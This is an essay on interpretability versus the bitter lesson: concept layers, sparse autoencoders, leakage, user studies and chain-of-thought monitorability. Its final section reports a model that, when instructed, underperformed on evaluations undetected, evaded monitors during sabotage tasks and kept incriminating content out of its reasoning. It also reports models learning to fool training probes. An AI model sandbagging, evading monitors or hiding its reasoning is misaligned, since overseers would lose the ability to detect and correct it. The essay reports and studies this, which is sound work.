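In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They went further than probing by changing the concepts they found.

Suppose someone nudges a model's hidden state slightly at a middle layer. The nudge changes the scores of the words the model might produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave them one matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, they then read a hidden state h as

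word scores = W · J · h,

where W is the model's output layer. The words with the highest scores are those that the hidden state generally disposes the model to say, even if it is not about to say them.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and at the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the hidden state alone, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

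The "ant" direction could contain some "6", so to test this the researchers also swapped the numbers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

The same kind of swap had no effect on other tasks. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network.

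| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it now includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently used another representation of the language to write Spanish, one that the word "Spanish" didn't control. If a concept layer displayed "Spanish" for this model, a user who edited that concept could change the named author but not the language of the text.

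Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 word directions are typically active at once, together accounting for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state, but that these directions have a large effect on reasoning. For another set of two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part redirected 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the word part later in the model.

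The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 became worse at translating and summarising than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

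So these models contain something like a concept layer with a very large side channel, though nobody designed them that way. They use named concepts for much of their multi-step reasoning and unnamed features for much of their grammar, recall and routine classification. This is consistent with the finding by Steerling's developers that a smaller version of the model did worse without its residual.

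The lens can only output words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary, so it can't reveal a concept that has no such word, and it shows even "prompt injection" as two separate entries. The researchers can't make sense of some of its output. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how the pattern changes with model size, which an argument from the bitter lesson would depend on most.

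### Concepts that come from the training text

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can pick up human concepts from human writing. A model that predicts what people will write about spiders has to keep track of roughly what people mean by "spider". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words also have a special role because a language model can only produce words. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual counterpart.

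In a September 2025 podcast, Sutton remarked on how much human knowledge language models contain. He also expected them to reach the limits of the available text and then lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, as the approach that relied on human knowledge and lost.

If Sutton is right, the human concepts in today's language models are weak evidence of what later systems will learn. A later system that learns mostly from experience would be less likely to organise its knowledge around our words. Results from AlphaZero suggest that it would still learn the human concepts its tasks require, along with others that we lack. A concept layer might therefore reduce performance only slightly in a model trained on text, but considerably more in the later system.

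As with CLIP's captions, no designer chose the concepts in the text used to train language models, so the success of these models also doesn't show that a designer's list of concepts would be useful.

### Does the match improve as models get stronger?

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, has conjectured that as models become stronger, they get harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. In his account, very simple models are easy to interpret because they do little. Somewhat stronger ones learn confused features that only partly match anything useful. Models near human ability learn crisp abstractions much like ours, and stronger ones learn better abstractions that are increasingly foreign to us.

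If this is correct, a concept layer should fit best in models of roughly human ability and reduce performance more in stronger ones. The bitter lesson would also lead us to expect the larger loss in stronger models. The conjecture is hard to test, though, because it doesn't specify where the turning points are, so a researcher who finds that legibility is falling could place the model on either of the two downward slopes.

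*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), the largest direct test in vision, found that units in image networks did not become easier to interpret with scale. It compared nine networks that differed in size, design and amount of training data. For each of 767 units, people studied images that made the unit respond strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images would make it respond more. This should be easy if the unit detects something recognisable, such as stripes.

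The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers and found no gain in interpretability from larger models or datasets. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the most recent seemed harder.

This challenges the hope that better models will become more legible by themselves. However, the study tested single units, and a network can clearly represent a concept such as "stripes" as a pattern across many units even if no single unit responds only to stripes. McGrath's probes and Gurnee's lens are both methods for finding such patterns. The vision result is therefore stronger evidence that individual units don't match concepts neatly than that large networks lack those concepts. Guide Labs' claim that alignment with human labels rises with scale doesn't contradict the vision result, because Steerling was trained on those labels.

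### When a missing concept distorts the others

Even where a network's features partly match human concepts, the relations between them can differ from what people expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Someone who descends towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles, which the traveller can't make sense of without a concept of depth.

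The researchers call a set of two named concepts and one hidden concept "frustrated" if the product of the signs of their three pairwise relations is negative. In one of their examples, a model has to tell gulls from terns. White upperparts tend to go with both a gull-like shape (+) and a solid wing pattern (+), but a solid wing pattern tends not to go with a gull-like shape (−). The product is negative, so leaving out the wing pattern gives a misleading picture of how the other two concepts are related.

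A simplified case of their formula shows how a hidden concept can affect accuracy. Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever a named concept plus a hidden one exceeds zero, and the model can see only the named one. Suppose also that

hidden = ρ × named + noise,

where the named concept and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. The best the model can do is to guess from the sign of the named concept, which is right with probability 1/2 + arctan(1 + ρ)/π.

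| Relation between hidden and named concept | Best accuracy from the named concept |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing (ρ = 0.5) | 81% |
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 75% |
| Opposing (ρ = −0.5) | 65% |

A model given both concepts would always be right in all three cases. The accuracy lost by omitting a concept therefore depends on how the concept relates to those on the list, as well as on how much it matters for the answer.

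In tests on 600 artificial datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate and worse at predicting the named concepts. An ordinary network did about as well with frustrating hidden concepts as with reinforcing ones, so the task had not become harder.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers tested the gull and tern photographs and a set of 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. For each, they had picked three concepts that formed a frustrated triple. Adding the third concept to the model lowered their measure of frustration, but the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488 in both cases). The result shows that a model's internal geometry can change when the model gets a missing concept. It doesn't show how often real concept lists have this problem or how much it reduces accuracy.

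### Finding the concepts after training

If people can't list the right concepts in advance, they could train the model without restrictions and look for its concepts afterwards. This seems to fit the bitter lesson better, because training then uses computation to find whatever works.

The most common tool for finding concepts in a trained model is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its encoder turns the activations a into feature values s, most of which are zero, and its decoder uses s to produce a reconstruction â. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|s|, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. Nobody specifies the features in advance, and a person or a language model later names each one, for example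 "legal contract", after looking at the texts or images that activate it most strongly.

Researchers have given convincing names to features found this way, but such names are weak evidence that the model uses the features. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and came close on tests of detecting and editing concepts. On artificial data with known features, trained sparse autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features.

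This resembles the problem with concept bottleneck models that scored well with random words as concepts. It also casts some doubt on Parisini and colleagues' measure of frustration, because they used a sparse autoencoder to get the machine's concepts for their comparison. Searching for concepts after training removes the hand-written list, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts found are the model's own.

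### Training a model to explain another model

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research lab Transluce, thinks the training objective needs to change. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, which is only loosely connected with explaining anything. He proposes training an AI assistant on a task, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain units in another model, that it can do well only by learning something important about that model's internal structure. He calls this scalable end-to-end interpretability and considers it the approach most consistent with the bitter lesson.

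He and his colleagues have built a version called a predictive concept decoder, which works as follows:

1. An encoder receives the activations of the model under study while that model processes some text, and reduces them to a short list of active concepts.
2. A decoder sees this list but not the activations, and predicts what the model will write.
3. Training on a large amount of web text adjusts both parts so that the predictions improve. This needs no human labels, because the model's own output provides the correct answers.
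4. Further training teaches the decoder to answer a user's questions about the model in ordinary language.

If a user asks why a model refused a request, the decoder might answer that the model treated the request as an attempt to get around its safety rules. The user could then check whether a matching concept was on the list. The short list serves a purpose here that it doesn't serve in a sparse autoencoder, because the decoder has no other access to the activations.

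Steinhardt and his colleagues report that the system could detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), hints that a model had used without admitting it, and facts that a model had inferred about its user. They also found that with more training data, the concepts became easier to interpret and the system performed better on such tasks. If that continues at larger scales, computation will improve the explanation without anyone having to restrict the model under study.

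But the short list is itself a concept layer, and it can leak in the same way. Training rewards the encoder and decoder for predicting the model's behaviour, so they could come to use a concept to carry information that has little to do with the name a person later gives it. The decoder can also answer correctly without finding the actual cause of the behaviour. If a model usually refuses questions about explosives, the decoder can predict a refusal from the topic alone and still offer a plausible explanation.

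Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant for claims that people can test, or for how much its concepts help a person predict the model. This would tie the concepts more closely to human understanding, although he accepts that another language model might have to replace the person during training. People would then also need a reason to trust the replacement.

Even a perfect explanation would not give users the control that a concept bottleneck model offers. An assistant could tell the birdwatcher that an ordinary network had overlooked the tanager's black wings, but she would still need a way to correct the network's answer. People can sometimes change an answer by editing concepts found after training, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant", but even in the largest models tested, such swaps failed on 30% of the questions.

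## Is a demand for legibility the same thing as a prior about how to solve the task?

Defenders of concept layers base their main reply to the bitter lesson on the difference between a prior and a demand for legibility. A prior is a guess about how to do the task well, and a developer with enough data and computation can do without it. Stockfish's developers, for example, wanted to win more games, so they had no reason to keep their named terms once a network played better without them. A legibility constraint exists so that people can check and correct a model, as a birdwatcher might want to correct a network's answer, rather than to raise the model's score. Greater capability doesn't by itself reduce the need for that checking.

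### A belief and a form

A demand for legibility differs from a prior because its effect doesn't fade as data accumulate. Suppose a birdwatcher wants to know what share of the tanagers in a forest are scarlet tanagers. She starts with a belief that it is half, and gives this belief the weight of ten sightings. If four in every five tanagers she then sees are scarlet tanagers, her estimate is 65% after 10 sightings and 79.7% after 1,000, so the data have almost erased the effect of her initial belief. But her club collects results on a form with boxes for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. She ticks 75% after 1,000 sightings, and she would still tick it after a million. The club designed the form to let members compare forests at a glance, not as a guess about tanagers.

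A developer who demands legibility has a problem of the following kind:

minimise L(θ) subject to R(θ) ≥ τ.

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its loss on the task, R is a score of how legible it is, and τ is the lowest legibility the developer will accept. If L*(τ) is the lowest loss that any permitted model can reach, the legibility requirement raises the lowest possible loss by L*(τ) − L*(0). This increase can't be negative, because every model that meets the requirement was also available without it. The knee x-ray models did slightly better with concepts, but only because training on limited data found a better model within the smaller family. The increase is zero if the best unrestricted model is already legible enough, and Rudin's argument about many almost equally good models implies that it is often close to zero.

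More computation lowers both L*(τ) and L*(0), but it gives nobody a reason to lower τ. A developer might reasonably raise τ for a more capable model because its mistakes could do more damage.

Guide Labs comes close to this position when it describes interpretability as "a first-class constraint of the training pipeline". In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) explain why the need for interpretability would outlast progress in AI. They list failures that persist or get worse as models grow, including hallucinations (confident false statements) and vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead. Ordinary tests can detect these failures but can't show why they happen. They also argue that behaviour alone can't fully establish alignment, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for.

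Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers the objection from the bitter lesson in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He denies that work informed by interpretability has to produce customised systems full of human knowledge. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each word stands in a text. Researchers studied what transformers had learned, found the limits of an early scheme, and designed better ones, which helped make very long inputs possible. He says this required "no assumptions about knowledge encoding, no human priors".

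The example is a good defence of studying models, but not of concept layers. The new encodings stayed in use because they improved performance, which is Sutton's own standard. A list of named concepts contains human assumptions, so its defenders also need the argument about purpose.

### What the difference in purpose leaves unanswered

*DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, an older forum post about the future of deep learning, predicts that both kinds of restriction will fail: "Human designed architectural constraint fails, as human designed architecture fails". Treating them alike makes sense because a restriction has the same effect on the loss whatever the designer's motive. The club's form leaves a permanent error of five percentage points, as a fixed false belief would. So everything statistical theory implies about error floors also applies to a legibility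 constraint.

Wanting legibility can be a reason to keep a concept layer even after it has started to hurt performance. But that doesn't mean the performance loss will stay small or that information will stay inside the layer. Leakage may be a worse problem for a constraint than for a prior, because when a constraint keeps useful information from the output, any way around it lowers the task loss, so training will tend to find one.

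The defender can do better by fixing the form of an interface and leaving its content to training. If the club printed a form with a box for every whole percentage, the largest rounding error would fall from 12.5 points to half a point, and members could still read it. For a model, the equivalent might be to require that each answer depend on at most 20 active units, and that a person be able to predict what switching one off will do. Nobody lists in advance what the units stand for, so training determines the vocabulary, the detectors and the rule, and more computation can improve all three. The predictive concept decoder, with its short list of learned concepts, has roughly this form.

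Unlike a hand-written list, such a rule lets training add a missing concept, but it also makes legibility harder to guarantee. If training chooses the units, some may not correspond to anything a person can recognise, so someone has to test them with people. The developer must also decide how to measure R. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that researchers have no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability, so they fall back on proxies such as how accurately a model predicts the named concepts.

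Guide Labs proposes five conditions instead of one score. An explanation has to be part of the model's ordinary computation, agree with the results of interventions, use only kinds of intervention that occurred in training, correspond to descriptions people understand, and account for enough of the prediction. These demands are sensible, but the company's training method adds a weighted interpretability loss to the task loss, which is not strictly a constraint. Training can make the model less legible whenever this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the weighted interpretability loss. To keep R above τ, a developer would have to measure R and increase the weight until R was high enough.

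### The dilemma

A critic can answer that a concept layer risks losing either accuracy or legibility. If the layer keeps information from the output that the task needs, the model becomes less accurate. If the layer lets that information through, the answer may depend on things the reader can't see, and the named values may tell her little about it. The four-concept bird model, which could name at most 16 of 20 species, was legible but inaccurate. Steerling, which has unnamed concepts and a residual, loses little performance but can predict through features that nobody has named.

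Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, accept both halves of the dilemma for models with side channels, and try to measure where a given model stands. Their method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each test input in the usual way.
2. Replace the side channel's values with values that don't depend on the input, such as their average over the training data. The answer can then depend on the input only through the named concepts.
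3. Count how often the two answers agree. This share is the Sidechannel Independence Score.

If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. The inequality the paper uses then gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, although the paper's worked example gives 2. The score also needs a baseline, because two unrelated predictors that each answer "yes" to 80% of yes-or-no questions will agree 68% of the time by chance.

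Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. They did so even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which are enough to compute the sum.

A side channel can supply missing information, but it can also make up for a rule that is too simple. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the concepts separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, so a model with a simple linear rule has to work out the answer in its side channel, even though the concepts fully determine it. Making the rule easier to read can therefore move computation into the side channel, where nobody can read it.

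Steerling would be a good candidate for this test. One could replace both the unnamed concepts and the residual with their averages, then count how often the predicted token stays the same. That count would show how far the named concepts determine the output.

### Is there a way between?

The simplest escape is a sufficient concept set, but few tasks come as close to having one as the knee x-rays do.

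Another possibility is to allow a side channel but penalize its use. Debot and Marra do this by adding a penalty to the training objective for every difference between the model's answers with and without the side channel's information. In the digit task, models with a flexible rule then reached high accuracy while hardly using the side channel. Models with a linear rule could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

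They also trained models to judge whether a celebrity looked young in a photograph. The most accurate linear model with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, compared with 84.94% without it. The penalty moved much of the weight from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair. So a model may use a side channel much more than it needs to, and a developer can remove the excess with little loss of accuracy. When the concepts are insufficient for the task, the penalty only lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up.

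The score also has a loophole, because it counts all concept values as readable. A model could score 100% while the difference between 0.73 and 0.95 for "black wing" carries hidden information. Penalising the side channel might even encourage this. Debot and Marra acknowledge that they assume this leakage has already been dealt with.

Espinosa Zarlenga takes the opposite approach and defends some of the leakage. His definition of task leakage is

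I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

which means that the model's value for a concept reveals more about the answer than the true label does, as the soft value for "black wing" did with the tanager and the goldfinch. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without leakage will then be too inaccurate to use.

He calls leakage benign if the model keeps its accuracy and still responds correctly when people change its concepts. To encourage this, he trains models to give the right answer when every concept is set to its true value. He hopes the extra information will then survive a correction. In the goldfinch example, a model with benign leakage would keep the clue about the wing bars somewhere else, so setting "black wing" to 1 would do no harm.

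This preserves people's ability to correct the model, but it doesn't help them read it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts can't fully explain a prediction even without leakage. That seems hasty, because if a strict model calls a goldfinch a tanager, its concept values and its rule do explain why it gave that answer, even though they can't explain why the correct answer is "goldfinch". A user who mainly wants to supply corrections could accept benign leakage, but an auditor who wants to know what a decision depended on could not.

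Legibility can also be part of what the whole network learns, without a separate layer. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) starts from transformers whose internal operations resemble logical operations on named detectors. Earlier versions performed as well as ordinary language models, but their readable parts did not make the whole model readable. The paper adds one term to the training loss and no new parameters. When each unit could use either an ordinary operation or the legible ones, the model sent 87% of the computation that mattered through the legible ones. One concept went from being spread over 562 units to a single unit that people could edit.

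This result is encouraging for the idea of fixing the form and learning the content. But the 87% figure measures use of the legible operations, not how well people understand them. Training on any such measure also risks improving the measure without improving legibility.

In its work on steering training, Goodfire describes how a model trained against a probe that detects unwanted behaviour may learn to fool the probe and keep the behaviour. Removing a concept's direction from the training updates can fail similarly, because the model finds another way to express the concept. Goodfire claims to have avoided the problem in one case by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. This reduced hallucinations, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. If this works more widely, developers could train for legibility without making the probe that measures it unreliable. Goodfire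 also suggests using some interpretability methods only for testing.

### Do readable concepts help people decide?

A constraint that has a drawback needs a benefit to justify it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) looked for such a benefit in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, which reports two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided whether a bird in a photograph was a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow.

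Each person judged ten items under one of four conditions. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The fourth could also change those concepts and watch the answer update. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of every ten.

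| Help from the model | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy. On the sparrows, only the two that included concepts improved it by a statistically significant amount over no help. But in both studies, showing the concepts did not produce significantly better overall results than showing the answer alone.

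The concepts did help in some situations. When the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. With the sparrows, people changed a concept in 33% of cases where the model had detected it wrongly and in 5% of cases where the model had detected it correctly, so they mostly used the feature as intended. They were correct on 88% of the birds when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't.

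About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the sparrows in that group rises to 86%, which is just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). But leaving them out partly undoes the random assignment, because people who experiment may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. That makes self-selection less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

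The sparrow test was also easier for the model than ordinary use would be. The researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the faults that make the standard bird labels unreliable.

The study doesn't test whether the benefit of showing concepts outweighs any loss of accuracy from using them, since every group with help got answers from the same concept model. A model without a concept layer might be more accurate. In the sparrow study, people who saw only the answer were right 85% of the time when the model was right and, by implication, about 55% of the time when it was wrong. If the model had been right on 90% of the birds and people had trusted it just as much, they would have scored about 82%, the same as people who saw the less accurate model's concepts. A concept layer that lowered a model's accuracy by ten points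 would therefore have cancelled its own benefit here.

Spotting fraud in an email is also very different from overseeing a model that can write and run its own programs. Orgad and colleagues, who want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible, concede that prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

Potts is optimistic about most of the sceptics' complaints. He answers the complaint that networks are too complex to understand by noting that people built them and can inspect every part, unlike the systems biologists study. He also disputes the claim that there are no practical results, citing a 2013 image classifier that its designers improved by looking at what its layers had learned.

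Potts finds the complaint about safety the hardest to answer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions, without tracing the cause to particular parts of the network. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The reply to the bitter lesson assumes that oversight needs legibility. On Potts's account, this is a reasonable expectation about the future, but the record doesn't yet show it.

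### What competition does to a costly constraint

If tests of behaviour are enough for developers, they have less reason to pay for anything else. Each developer also sets the constraint for itself. By Guide Labs' scaling fit, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes 18% more computation, which comes to $90 million on a training run that costs $500 million. A competitor that sets a lower τ can spend that money on a better model.

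A concept module doesn't have to add much overhead. Guide Labs reports that Steerling's makes up 4% of the model's parameters, and expects the same design to take up less than 1% of the largest models. Forcing a model to rely on its named concepts would be a bigger drawback, but Steerling doesn't have to rely on them.

Some customers, such as hospitals, may pay for legibility, and a regulator can require it. Where neither applies, companies that ignore the case for oversight could sell better models than those that accept it. The bitter lesson could then come true through the market, even if nobody has refuted that case and the distinction between demanding legibility and having a prior about how to solve the task is sound.

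### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have faced this choice for years. A traditional system passes readable results from one stage to the next. It detects cars, pedestrians and lanes, predicts where the cars and pedestrians will move, and then plans a path. An end-to-end system learns to turn data from cameras and other sensors into control commands.

Tesla moved to the end-to-end approach for city streets with version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024. According to its release notes, one network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, gave the bitter lesson as one reason for the decision. He also objected to the readable interface itself, which again has an incomplete vocabulary. A planner needs to know whether birds on a road are about to cross it or only standing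 there, but it is hard to write a list of categories that covers every such intention.

Waymo has kept more of the readable structure. In late 2025 it described a system whose parts exchange learned embeddings, so that training can improve all of them together. The system also outputs objects, their properties and a map of the road, which Waymo uses to check planned paths and to evaluate the system in simulation. In the terms used here, it has a named layer beside a wide side channel. Waymo has carried passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, so readable outputs are compatible with a working product. The two companies also differ in their sensors, maps and operating areas, so comparing them can't show how much the readable outputs reduce performance, if at all.

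UniAD, a research system published in 2023, offers a more controlled comparison. It trains detection, mapping, prediction and planning together. When its designers trained only the planner, the planned paths led to collisions nearly twice as often, so the other tasks seemed to help. But the stages in UniAD pass learned lists of numbers to one another, and the readable boxes and maps are a by-product of those lists, so the planner was never restricted to named concepts. The test also used recorded drives, in which the car's plan can't affect what happens next. Other researchers later found that a planner could do about as well on such recordings using mainly the car's own speed and recent movement, with little or no view of the road. UniAD shows that learning to name things can help a planner, much as concept labels helped with the knee x-rays, but not that a planner can work from the names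 alone.

### Chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering, is readable, though nobody designed it as a concept layer. In the early 2020s, researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when they wrote out the steps, so legibility came with a gain in performance. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write out their steps at length.

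Writing out its reasoning helps a model because anything it writes down goes back through the whole network. The model can do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, but this lets it build on earlier results. Human language also restricts the reasoning very little. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, and a model that needs more room can write more. Using human language fixes the form of the reasoning but leaves its content to training, which is the kind of constraint that the reply to the bitter lesson requires.

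However, the answer need not depend on the text, because a model's hidden states can carry information that it never writes down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the chance to read a model's reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that current models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. The company found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text will have trouble hiding anything in it.

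Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

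OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good news if the flags are reliable, but to the extent that they depend on reading the chain of thought, a model that is harder to monitor would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

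Astra's design caused a separate argument. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes a "looped" transformer, which sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes a word, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. Kahn cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. If those figures carried over to a commercial product, a company that did not use loops would need two to ten times as much computation for the same result. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy, so a developer could gain from it even if it saved no computation.

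Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) partly supports him. The researchers measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control their chain of thought when they use one. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to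 monitor as the models become more intelligent.

Chain of thought poses a problem for the reply to the bitter lesson. It became common because it improved performance, and legibility was a side benefit. As ordinary scaling lets models do more without written reasoning, they are starting to bypass this readable layer, and the benefit is shrinking even though nobody has decided that oversight matters less.

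Other evidence points the same way, with some exceptions. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute had tested before release. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a monitoring model in one British test missed more violations when it was also given the written reasoning, though such text helped in other studies. Inc. Russia, reporting on OpenAI's November study, notes that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

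Developers can still choose to keep the reasoning readable. Inc. Russia also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor, but this legibility would require extra computation on every request.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the competitive point to Pachocki after the news about Astra. Even if OpenAI goes no further, he wrote, "others might". He wants an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, with detailed technical specifications. Every company would have to meet the same τ, so none would lose customers by doing so. The standard would also need a measure of R that developers can't satisfy with text that looks honest but leaves out what matters. OpenAI's two measures don't yet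 provide that, since neither directly tests whether a monitor would catch a model misbehaving.
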